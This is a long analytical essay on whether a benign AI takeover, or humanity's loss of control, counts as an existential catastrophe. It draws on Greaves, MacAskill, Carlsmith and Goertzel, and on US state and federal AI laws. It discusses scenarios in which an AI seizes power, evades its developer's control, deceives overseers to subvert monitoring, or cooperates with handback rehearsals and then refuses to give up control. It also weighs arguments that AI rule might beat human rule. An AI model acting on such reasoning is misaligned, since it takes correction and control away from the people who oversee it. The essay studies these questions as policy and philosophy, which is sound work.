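If the definition refers to actual value, nobody can apply it with certainty until history is over, because a machine might rule kindly for ten thousand years and cruelly from then on. Oddly, the definition would also count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if, through a chain of accidents, the help led to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this tolerable but prefers expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. On her definition, an existential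 catastrophe permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where "humanity" means all intelligent, sentient life that originates on Earth. She suggests 90 per cent as a large fraction, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

Suppose the best future people could feasibly reach is worth 100 and immediate extinction is worth 0. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) gives figures close to his own views: an 80 per cent chance that humanity survives the century and, if it does, a future 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. Someone who accepts the same chance of survival but expects survivors to reach 90 would put it at 72. Now suppose a kind machine takes over and permanently fixes the value of the future.

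| Value the ruler fixes | Compared with an expected 8 | Compared with an expected 72 | Compared with the best feasible 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Down 88% | Down 99% | Down 99% |
| **10** | Up 25% | Down 86% | Down 90% |
| **50** | Up 525% | Down 31% | Down 50% |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the ruler that fixes the future's value at 10 has caused an existential catastrophe if people would otherwise have done well, but has slightly improved matters if they would not have. Whether the ruler's takeover counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on how well humanity would have run its own affairs, which is irrelevant under the control definition.

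Some events might be as good as existential catastrophes are bad. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call them existential eucatastrophes, and Greaves defines one as an event that at least roughly doubles expected value. Past candidates include the origin of life and the industrial revolution, and she lists "friendly" advanced AI as a possible future one. The ruler that lifts expected value from 8 to 50 would easily qualify, so a takeover that is a catastrophe under the control definition could be a eucatastrophe when judged by value. But an obedient machine might deliver the same 50 while leaving people in charge. A ruler that does better than people would probably have done may still be worse than another machine they could have built.

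### When people learn the truth about their ruler

Expected value also depends on whose probabilities one uses and from what time. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent, while everyone outside the inner circle still hopes to overthrow it. She thinks the takeover is the catastrophe, and that learning the truth later would only give people evidence of it.

A kind ruler raises the same problem. Suppose its subjects think there is a 90 per cent chance that its kindness will last, making the future worth 50, and a 10 per cent chance that it will end, making the future worth 0. The expected value is 45. Then they find proof that the kindness will end. One way to evaluate an event is by what people should believe after learning of it, which philosophers call conditioning. By this method, the expected value drops to 0 and finding the proof was the catastrophe. Greaves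 prefers counterfactual imaging, which asks what the event itself would change if it happened and the past stayed as it was. Finding the proof doesn't change how the ruler will behave, so by this method the expected value stays at 45, and one has to look to the takeover for a catastrophe.

For people born under the ruler, the takeover is already part of what they know, so relative to their evidence it causes no loss. Greaves answers that one can still judge the event by the evidence available before it happened. Otherwise, a benign ruler could escape blame simply by lasting until nobody remembered having any other prospect.

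### Whose potential, and who fulfils it

Most writers on existential catastrophe define it by loss of potential. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, as Greaves reconstructs it, covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's 2020 definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* points out that humanity's potential can go unrealised even if the species survives indefinitely, so benign domination could qualify under either definition.

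Whether benign domination destroys humanity's potential depends on whose potential is meant. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that people create. If the ruler is a moral agent, its achievements count too, and a takeover transfers the potential without destroying it. If only people count, the answer depends on whether their potential is what could happen to them or what they could do. A musically gifted child whose guardian hires an orchestra to play at home every night will hear wonderful music without fulfilling any musical potential. People under a kind ruler might similarly benefit from science, politics and the settlement of space without fulfilling their own potential in any of them.

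Potential is often read as the value of the best future still open. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the word "open" is a problem here, because an excellent future is open to a totalitarian regime or a machine ruler in the sense that it could choose that future if it wanted, just as Carlsmith could jump out of a window, although he won't. In this sense hardly any ruler destroys potential. The losses in the last column of the table are large only on the assumption that the ruler has made every better future impossible.

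Greaves makes a similar objection, using the example of a global dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. The best future is still possible, so on this reading the dictatorship has destroyed no potential, yet the definition should plainly include it. Another reading takes potential to be the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. Greaves rejects this too, because part of what is wrong with a permanent dictatorship is that nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy under it. For benign domination, it is also unclear whose policy this would be. If "humanity" includes the ruler, the expected value is calculated as though the ruler governed perfectly. If it doesn't, the best policy available to people might be no more than petitioning the ruler.

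Greaves concludes that potential should be understood as expected value. On that view, a future that people cannot steer can still fulfil their potential if it is good enough. The example of the gifted child suggests why some would disagree. They think it matters that people act and make decisions. This is a disagreement about what is valuable, so they can count acting and deciding as part of the future's value without a separate concept of potential.

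### The control definition as a stand-in

Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a definition without evaluative terms might have advantages, for example in some scientific settings where people discourage explicit value judgments. Greaves is not convinced, and notes that the only existing definitions of this kind are based on extinction. The control definition is nearly descriptive too, since whether humans would prevail in a conflict with machines is a question of fact, though a difficult one.

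Greaves also explains that people can arrive at such definitions by starting with a judgment of value and then replacing some of the evaluative language with a description of the cases they believe are important. Her example is the requirement that the loss be permanent. If a sadist created an astronomical number of people this century who all lived in torment, and everything then returned to normal, this could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would. Requiring permanence excludes this case, but the narrower definition is still useful because nobody expects the case to happen.

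The control definition might also be a stand-in for a definition based on value. It would work well if almost every way of losing control ruined the future, because people could then watch for loss of control without settling arguments about value. It would give the wrong result for benign domination if humans lost control but the future kept most of its value. A supporter of the definition can reply that such cases are too unlikely to matter, or that a future under a kind ruler would also lose most of its value.

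### Kindness that ends and mistakes that nobody corrects

Human governments don't stay benign, but people can vote them out, rebel or wait for a dictator to die. They would have no remedy against a machine they couldn't overrule if its goals drifted or had been subtly wrong from the start.

Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether mistakes can be corrected. Suppose a self-governing humanity has a 1 per cent chance each century of making a disastrous mistake, and after one, a 25 per cent chance each century of putting it right. In the long run it will be in good condition for 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or about 96 per cent, of the time. Under a ruler that makes such mistakes equally often, but whose mistakes nobody can correct, humanity will on average be in good condition for only about 10 per cent of the first thousand centuries. If the ruler makes them a tenth as often, the figure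 rises to only about 63 per cent.

A defender of the ruler has two good answers. The first is that a superintelligence might notice its own mistakes much faster than people would. This is plausible for mistakes of fact, because a wrong belief about the atmosphere will eventually conflict with measurements. It is less plausible for mistakes about what to value, because a ruler that cares about the wrong thing will see nothing to correct. The second is that people make irreversible mistakes too. If the self-governing humanity in the example also had a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each century, its share of the thousand centuries in good condition would fall to about 61 per cent, slightly below that of the careful ruler. MacAskill's illustrative figure for the present century is 20 per cent, although it includes the danger from AI.

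Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, posted online in 2024, considers the plan of letting an AI take over and making sure it is "somehow OK". He regards this as an extremely risky last resort. The builders could never intervene again, so they would have to foresee every way the AI's values might go wrong as it improved itself, and solve every problem in advance.

Carlsmith then raises a difficulty for his own side. Everyone who dies gives up the chance to correct the future, and people don't usually conclude that the future will be worthless. They trust later generations to argue, learn and correct themselves, even though those generations will not share all their values. He suspects that some writers on AI demand more control over the future than anyone has ever had or needed. A civilisation of many AIs that argued with one another and changed their minds might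 deserve some of the same trust. A single ruler with fixed goals is harder to trust in this way, because it could stop the arguing and correcting that the trust depends on.

### A good future that falls far short

A ruler could stay kind, make no obvious mistakes and still waste most of the value that was possible. MacAskill argues that a future could be wonderful by present standards and yet fall radically short of the best feasible one. Many people would describe utopia as a society like their own, without its worst flaws and with plenty of the things they already want. He thinks the gap between that society and the best feasible future might be much larger than the gap between it and the present. Yet a kind ruler that asked people today what they wanted might build that society and make it permanent.

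*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares the best futures to an island that an expedition is trying to reach, which might be large and close or small and hard to find. It calls a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. One reason to think the island is small, meaning that few futures are eutopias, is that value may behave like a product of several factors. If there are ten factors and a ruler scores 0.8 on each, the future has 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the maximum value. If the ruler scores 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the last, perhaps because it mistreats conscious machines, the future has 10 per cent.

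*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing, although people could easily bring one about. The objection makes a guaranteed mediocre future look better than it does in the model, because a free humanity might create a future worse than nothing.

MacAskill thinks that people have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, many futures are still open and people make major decisions after careful reflection. A benign ruler might well keep the risk low, but it would fail the other conditions if it had already decided where humanity was going. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call a civilisation locked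 into the values of 21st-century humans dystopian. A ruler that served present human wishes too faithfully could cause such a lock-in.

None of this counts against AI rule as such. MacAskill lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as an example of a near-total loss of value. Yet *No Easy Eutopia* allows in a footnote that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. The two claims are consistent only if most disempowerment would be by systems with the wrong moral view. The danger of a mediocre future comes from settling on a moral view too early, which people could do without AI in charge.

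### Self-government as part of the value

If the ruler is reliably kind and wise and keeps revising its plans, the objections about kindness, mistakes and mediocrity lose their force, but people may still value governing themselves for its own sake. Value-based definitions can allow for this. Greaves notes that a sufficiently large loss of value other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process.

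If the value of a future is a sum, and an existential catastrophe means losing at least 50 per cent of it, then self-government has to supply at least half of the total for its loss alone to qualify. If welfare contributes 70 points and self-government 30, a kind ruler that takes away all self-government destroys 30 per cent of the value, which is a terrible loss but not an existential catastrophe. Most people in history had little say in how their country was run, and few people would conclude that their lives had less than half the value of a modern voter's. But they belonged to a species that still made its own decisions, and somebody might value that separately.

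If value is instead a product, a future that scores 0.1 on self-government loses 90 per cent of its value however happy people are. Someone might accept this if they think happiness and knowledge are worth much less to humanity when somebody else has arranged them. It is a strong view, because even a perfect score on welfare could not make up for the loss. Republicans could adopt either view, since they have not agreed on how much non-domination is worth.

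### Carlsmith's last step

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives one of the best-known arguments that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He set out six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (65 per cent).
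- There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
- Some of the systems people deploy seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
- This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
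- The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimates had shifted and his overall figure was now more than 10 per cent. He did not publish new figures for the separate steps, so the 95 per cent dates from 2021 and may no longer have been his view by then. He said in the report that he had not thought about that step very much. Leaving it out would raise the original total only to about 5.4 per cent.

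He is confident mainly because he doesn't expect intelligent machines to discover the right values by themselves. A program built to lose at chess will get better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, and will not come to see that it ought to win. He does mention other grounds for hope, including that the machines might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or might partly share human values.

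The 95 per cent figure applies to systems that have taken power against their designers' intentions and done enormous damage on the way, so it is of little use in judging a ruler that people had deliberately and successfully made kind. Carlsmith also restricts the claim to unintentional disempowerment. He thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be right, and denies that humans have a deep right to power over the systems they build. He wants people to choose such a path knowingly, after they have had time to understand the stakes.

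Carlsmith's 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* explicitly does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AIs, without manipulation or coercion, as a "loss of control", even if the AIs end up running civilisation. The result could still be bad, but he thinks writers on AI safety have been too interested in such outcomes and have confused them with the problem of AIs that seize power. He allows that people may ultimately hand over decision-making altogether, but he would first like them to have superintelligent assistants that help them understand the choice while they continue to exercise real agency.

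The essay also questions whether human control is always good. If AIs can be wronged, keeping them under control may be unjust, and a rogue AI with decent values might produce a better future than a human dictator would. Carlsmith worries that his research will help people mistreat AIs, but he assumes that it is better for people to know how to prevent AIs from going rogue, however they then use that ability. He works at the AI company Anthropic, as he disclosed in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

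His position differs from the control definition mainly over consent. Under the control definition, a knowing and voluntary transfer of power is no different from a seizure, because both end human dominance. But consent is a weaker safeguard if the transfer is irreversible, because the people who agreed to it would be choosing for every later generation, and none of those generations could withdraw.

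## Cases that test the definition

A disaster in which people kept control would show that loss of control is not necessary for a technological catastrophe, and a harmless loss of control would show that it is not sufficient. Supporters of the control definition need only show that loss of control is sufficient. But disasters that leave humans dominant still matter to them, because some look very much like losses of control that the definition has missed.

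### A war that gives control to nobody

Baum (2014) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute writes in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* that smoke from burning cities is a greater danger in a nuclear war than radiation. The smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and the famine could threaten billions of people and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein once feared that radiation would wipe out humanity, but Baum writes that a nuclear war would not produce enough of it.

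Suppose a hundred million people survive the war. No machine rules them, and they usually win when they compete with wolves or deer for land, so human dominance is intact. The death toll is enough to make the war a catastrophe, but it doesn't reflect the fact that the survivors can no longer light a city or vaccinate a continent. If the war leaves only two buttons working on the panel of eight, people's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1, even though nobody has taken the other six buttons.

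A war can destroy most of people's control over the environment, meaning how much they can bring about, and still leave them dominant, because dominance is a matter of rank. The definition should therefore count a loss of control whether or not anyone else gains it. It also needs to measure the loss against how much control people had before, since people ten thousand years ago had little control over their surroundings but had not suffered a catastrophe.

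How long the loss of control lasts depends on what survives. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one spares knowledge, coordination and the means of rebuilding. An engineered pandemic might kill as many people as a nuclear war but leave libraries, farmland and power stations intact. Unlike the subjects of a machine ruler, the survivors of either disaster would have no opponent trying to stop them from recovering.

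Some technologies, however, would make recovery harder. One example, discussed by Baum, is cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five or ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without it, and farmers might not know which crops to plant. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could cause human extinction. In this case, people would lose control of the climate without anyone taking it from them.

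### Rule by a few people

A small group could also use AI to take control from everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which one country, one company or even one person gains almost all global power. An automated army might be seized by foreign enemies, the companies that build it or politicians already in office. A cyber-attack would be especially attractive because it could both disable the country's defences and give the attacker control of its army.

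Economic growth could have a similar effect if it kept accelerating. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and one is a year ahead. While economies double every two years, the leader is about 1.4 times as large as its rival. Once they double every three months, the same one-year lead makes it about 16 times as large.

Under the control definition, rule by a kind machine that nobody controls is a catastrophe, but rule by a tyrant with an obedient machine army is not, because humans are still dominant under a human dictator. Most people would reject this conclusion, including many who dislike the idea of a kind machine ruler.

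Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks the opposite ranking is plausible. He argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are much nicer, more patient and more honest. He therefore expects future AI systems to meet those standards better, on average, than a randomly selected human would. He describes his note as rough, and the comparison is uncertain on both sides. A person who seized the world would probably be more ruthless than most, and an AI that did so would not be a typical polite assistant. Even so, the comparison is close enough to show that knowing whether a ruler is human or AI is not enough to tell whether its rule is a catastrophe.

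One could object that most people have never had much control to lose. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson himself says that democracy has been more the exception than the rule in history. If rule by a few is a catastrophe, most of recorded history might seem to qualify. But earlier rulers never governed the whole world, and they all eventually died. They also depended on their subjects, whereas a ruler with a machine army and workforce might not need anyone.

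Even the ruler's death might not restore anyone's control. Suppose the machines kept enforcing the dead ruler's orders and overruled anyone who tried to change them. No living person would then be in charge, and human dominance would be over. Under the control definition, a catastrophe would occur when the ruler died, although the subjects' lives might not have changed.

The definition should therefore ask whether most people can affect the large decisions, directly or through institutions, and not just whether some human can. It is hard to say how widely people must share control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but leave open how influence is distributed among people. "Most people" is also a rough standard, but it is clear enough to classify a world owned by one company as a catastrophe.

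### Handing over control and taking it back

People often give up control willingly. A patient under general anaesthetic can't decide anything for several hours, but nobody calls that a disaster, because the patient agreed to it and expects to wake up. Similarly, a society might let machines run its railways, hospitals and courts. As long as people could take these back even if the machines resisted, humans would remain dominant. Under the control definition, this would not be a catastrophe, which seems right.

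The phrase "could take these back" is hard to define. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. A society that delegates nearly everything may have little influence now but an excellent chance of recovering it. Another may still hold elections and pass laws while its chance of changing anything important shrinks, because formal authority can outlast effective influence. Sienicki and Sienicki say people need institutions through which they can change the machines' objectives, challenge decisions and revise the whole arrangement, but don't need to supervise every machine.

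Taking back control can also become too harmful. People could stop spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet at any time. But if greenhouse gas emissions continued for fifty years while the particles offset the warming, stopping would bring most of the postponed warming within a few years. People would still be able to stop, but each year of emissions would give them more reason not to.

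Baum finds a similar dilemma in the film *Transcendence* (2014), in which an AI is steadily taking over the world and doing much good. The people close to it become suspicious and decide to shut it down, which also means losing the internet and perhaps other electronics. Baum says one could argue that they should have left it running, because humanity's long-term prospects might be poor without those technologies. More important for the control definition, the AI is still in control, so the people succeed only by persuading it to shut itself down.

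A voluntary transfer should therefore count as reversible only if people have a realistic chance of reversing it without the new ruler's permission and without losses they couldn't bear. They could partly test this in advance. For instance, a country could run its power grid without AI for a week each year to see whether its engineers still had the necessary skills. The exercise would be weaker evidence that a machine that might resist would give up control, since it could cooperate with every rehearsal and refuse when people wanted control back permanently.

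### A nanny for two hundred years

Some writers want a machine to rule for a limited time. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes a guardian that would delay the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence with unpredictable results. People would use the delay to work out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

The "AI Nanny" would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge number of robots. Its instructions would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and it would have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would have to give up control within 200 years, a figure Goertzel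 calls somewhat arbitrary.

His argument has five premises. He thinks that nobody can in practice halt technological progress, that progress lets people do more damage with less skill and money, and that governments will be increasingly unable to prevent it. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably produce a good Singularity. His last premise, a value judgment, is that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable.

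Baum's figures for nuclear war give some support to the worry about damage. He cites an estimated risk of 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 200 years would be about 18 to 87 per cent. A nanny that prevented such wars might leave people with more control in the long run than they would have without it.

Under the control definition, the catastrophe happens on the day the nanny takes charge, even if it later gives up control on schedule. This is too strict, because a short loss of control that made later self-government more secure would resemble the patient's anaesthetic. But Goertzel's nanny differs from an anaesthetic because it would rule for two hundred years, or about eight generations. Unless it abolished involuntary death, nobody who agreed to it would live to see it end, and some people would spend their whole lives under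 it.

The nanny would also not return control to humans. Goertzel compares it to a human nanny who looks after children until they grow up and then leaves, but he would instruct the AI to cede the world to a more intelligent one. He hopes people will have decided by then what should come next, and says he has no idea what will happen. People would have some protection, because the nanny would have a strong inhibition against any action that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This should cover an unpopular choice of successor. A majority might not be able to use it to dismiss the nanny early, since Goertzel does not include a right of dismissal.

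All these safeguards depend on the nanny's goals. Goertzel sees no reason for them to change, because he thinks power corrupts humans for psychological reasons that need not apply to machines. He admits that nobody can specify the goals perfectly. The nanny would have instructions to consider whether it was misinterpreting its goals, but it might misinterpret those instructions too. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, Goertzel's fourth premise fails, and people would have no more reason to trust the nanny to give up control than to trust a permanent ruler to stay kind.

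Not every version of the plan has the nanny leave. Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever. The definition therefore must account for how long people will lack control and how likely they are to regain it. A leaving date in the nanny's instructions is good evidence of that likelihood only if someone could enforce it, or if there are strong independent reasons to expect the nanny to obey.

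### A system that people may never have controlled

In *Technosphere*, the geologist Peter Haff (2023) says that people already live inside a system they do not control. He calls this system the technosphere, the interlinked network of the world's humans and technology, including farms, computers, armies, schools and governments. Nobody designed it as a whole. Haff describes it as "largely beyond human control" and says that nobody can now undo the effects of its becoming autonomous.

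His reasons go back to an earlier paper, *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014), which sets out six rules for how people and large technologies affect each other. One is the rule of impotence, that most humans cannot significantly influence large technological systems. Another is the rule of control, which *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (Mendes, 2021) explains to mean that people cannot control a system that can behave in more ways than they can. Engineers design a navy ship so that its crew can manage everything it does, but Haff writes that the technosphere is "not a giant version of a navy ship".

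If Haff is right, the control definition faces a dilemma. Either the catastrophe happened some time ago and hardly anyone noticed, or humanity has no control to lose, as in the objection that Chin and colleagues discuss. Haff also describes something like benign domination. Under his rule of provision, a system has to give its parts an environment in which they can do their work. The technosphere therefore supplies people with food, medicine and gadgets, and in return they keep it running. He says its purpose is its own survival, though he does not think having a purpose requires consciousness.

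The best reply is that influence and control are different. People can influence an outcome, by making it more or less likely, without being able to achieve it reliably. Suppose that each of the eight buttons gives its own future a 30 per cent chance and every other future a 10 per cent chance. Someone who presses the third button is three times as likely to get the third future as any other single future, but will get a different one 70 per cent of the time. Empowerment is then about 0.15 bits, compared with 3 bits on the reliable panel. A population without full control can still lose this remaining influence, for example if somebody cuts the wires.

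Haff accepts part of this reply. He writes that the technosphere responds to what people do, even though they don't control it. Mendes notes that the rule of control leaves room for some people to influence how the system develops. Haff also suggests a bargain, which would be possible only if people had some influence. They would support rising energy use and, in exchange, direct more of the energy to medicine or to removing carbon from the air.

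Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, think Haff seriously underestimates people's ability to direct technology. They agree that existing investments make large systems hard to change, since the owners of coal and oil plants want their money back. But they cite the worldwide ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power as examples of deliberate change. They distinguish individual agency from "macro-agency", the collective ability of governments and other institutions to direct large technologies. A country may therefore be able to change its power grid even if a single voter cannot.

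Haff could answer that such decisions only replace one technology with another, since refrigerators still work without CFCs and German homes still have electricity. His main concern is total energy use, which he thinks must keep rising if human well-being is to improve. He also says that physical limits determine which humane goals people can achieve. These are reasons to doubt that people can shrink the system as a whole, but not that they have a say in what it consists of. The choice between nuclear power and solar panels, or between more weapons and more hospitals, is a large part of what anyone would want to control.

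Mendes, summarising Haff, says that the technosphere is not yet autonomous enough to do without human labour. People also depend on the technosphere, and Haff estimates that without it the human population would fall to near its Stone Age level. If a technology ended the technosphere's need for people while people still needed the technosphere, they would lose much of the influence they still have. Under the control definition, that can count as a loss even though humanity was never fully in charge.

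### An amended definition

These cases suggest that a technology is catastrophic if it meets two conditions. First, it causes most people to lose most of their control over the large decisions that shape their societies and surroundings. Second, it leaves them with less than a 50% chance of regaining that control within a human lifetime, through their own efforts and without suffering more than they could bear.

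"Control" here includes influence, exercised alone or through institutions, but only as much of it as people would keep if a ruler stopped cooperating. Applied to the cases, the definition gives these results:

| | Who loses control | Over what | For how long | Chance of recovery | Catastrophic loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **War, followed by rebuilding** | All survivors | Farming, industry | Decades | Good | No, but the deaths make it a catastrophe |
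| **War, with lasting ruin** | All survivors | Farming, industry, perhaps climate | Centuries | Poor | Yes |
| **One person with a machine army** | Nearly everyone | All large decisions | Perhaps beyond the ruler's death | Poor | Yes |
| **Reversible delegation** | Everyone | Whatever they delegate | Until they want it back | Good | No |
| **Goertzel's nanny** | Everyone | Security and new technology, perhaps much more | Up to 200 years, then another AI takes over | Doubtful | Probably |
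| **Haff's technosphere** | Nobody, compared with today | The growth of the system | Already the case | Not applicable | No |
| **Permanent benign domination** | Everyone | All large decisions | Permanently | None | Yes |

The thresholds are partly arbitrary, like the 50 or 90 per cent that Greaves suggests for loss of expected value. A lifetime is a reasonable limit because someone who loses control for longer never gets it back. But with a limit of 300 years, a nanny that reliably returned control to humans after 200 would not count as a catastrophe. The definition also judges an event by people's prospects at the time, so a loss could count even if they later recovered against the odds. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that a low estimated chance of recovery does not prove that a loss is permanent.

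A reader who sees nothing wrong with a permanent, benevolent ruler will still reject the last verdict in the table. The amendments do not address this objection, because they only exclude cases in which the loss of control is brief, reversible or limited. They do exclude some benevolent machines. A machine that could only stop people from building nuclear weapons would take away one large decision and leave the rest, so it would not be a catastrophe under the amended definition. It would be one if it could extend its own powers, because people would then keep their other decisions only as long as the machine let them.

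## What laws, official reports and expert surveys count as catastrophe

American lawmakers have mostly defined AI catastrophe by deaths and damage, so an AI that took over the world but treated everyone well would largely fall outside their definitions. European officials and international groups of scientists have described loss of control without requiring that anyone be hurt. The best-known surveys of AI researchers combine extinction and disempowerment in one question, so readers can't tell which one the researchers expect.

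### Deaths and damage in California and New York

California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than a billion dollars of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

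- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control is therefore one way a model can cause a catastrophe, but it is not a catastrophe in itself. The reporting rules treat it similarly. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and one kind is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", which requires at least one death or injury. The legislature lists loss of control beside hacking and biological attacks in the findings at the start of the act without mentioning injuries, which appear only in the binding definitions.

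Another reporting rule comes closer to covering a benevolent AI ruler. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. But the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law defines that risk by the same threshold of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceived its developers so that it could govern people well would be reportable only if the deception made such harm more likely.

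The property threshold might cover some benign rulers by accident. A machine that seized the world's farms and power stations would deprive their owners of property worth far more than a billion dollars, even if it then ran them well. But a machine that left legal ownership unchanged and overruled the owners whenever it disagreed with them might take no property, so the threshold might not cover it even though everybody had to obey it.

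The law requires the harm to arise from a single incident, so it does not fit gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through thousands of separate decisions. It also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If Congress lawfully put a machine in charge of the country, a developer could argue that whatever followed was outside the definition.

New York has adopted almost the same wording. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced New York's own term for serious harm with California's "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI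 Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California gives them 15 days. Under the Act, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property, so shareholders could not use their losses to reach the threshold if their companies became worthless because a machine now made all the decisions.

Writing a law this way makes sense because courts can count the dead and estimate damage. Human dominance depends on who would win a conflict that has not happened, which courts cannot easily establish. Both laws also have the modest purpose of making companies publish their safety plans and report incidents. But California has no routine for reconsidering the choice. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the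 legislature did not include "catastrophic risk" in that review.

### Bills before Congress

The states' wording may become federal law. Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and that the companies would put up less resistance to a federal bill modelled on those laws. The main candidate, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), uses the same thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars.

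The bill differs from the state laws in its list of critical safety incidents, where the entry reads only "Loss of control of such model." The entry does not mention death or injury, so a developer would have to report a model that escaped and did only good. However, the bill does not define loss of control, and a developer might reasonably ask whether to report a model that ignored one instruction.

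The change affects only reporting. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Since the bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, the Secretary could learn that a company had lost control of a benevolent model and still have no grounds for an emergency order. The bill's standard for adequate safety is even more favourable to such a model, because a developer meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that took power and cured most diseases would bring enormous benefits, and its taking power would not add to its catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

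The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for, among other things, the likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario". A system meets the bill's definition if it acts contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, alters safety constraints without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its makers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. A seventh alternative covers other unpredictable behaviour, and is the only one that requires the behaviour to be "harmful to humanity".

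A benevolent machine that seized power against its makers' wishes would meet several of the six parts of the bill's definition that do not mention harm. So would a chatbot that replied in English after being told to use French. The definition is this broad because it depends on whether the machine obeys, regardless of the stakes. It would not cover a machine that people deliberately built to rule them and that governed exactly as they intended, even if nobody could ever remove it. On voluntary transfers of power, the bill is therefore close to Carlsmith's view and conflicts with the control definition.

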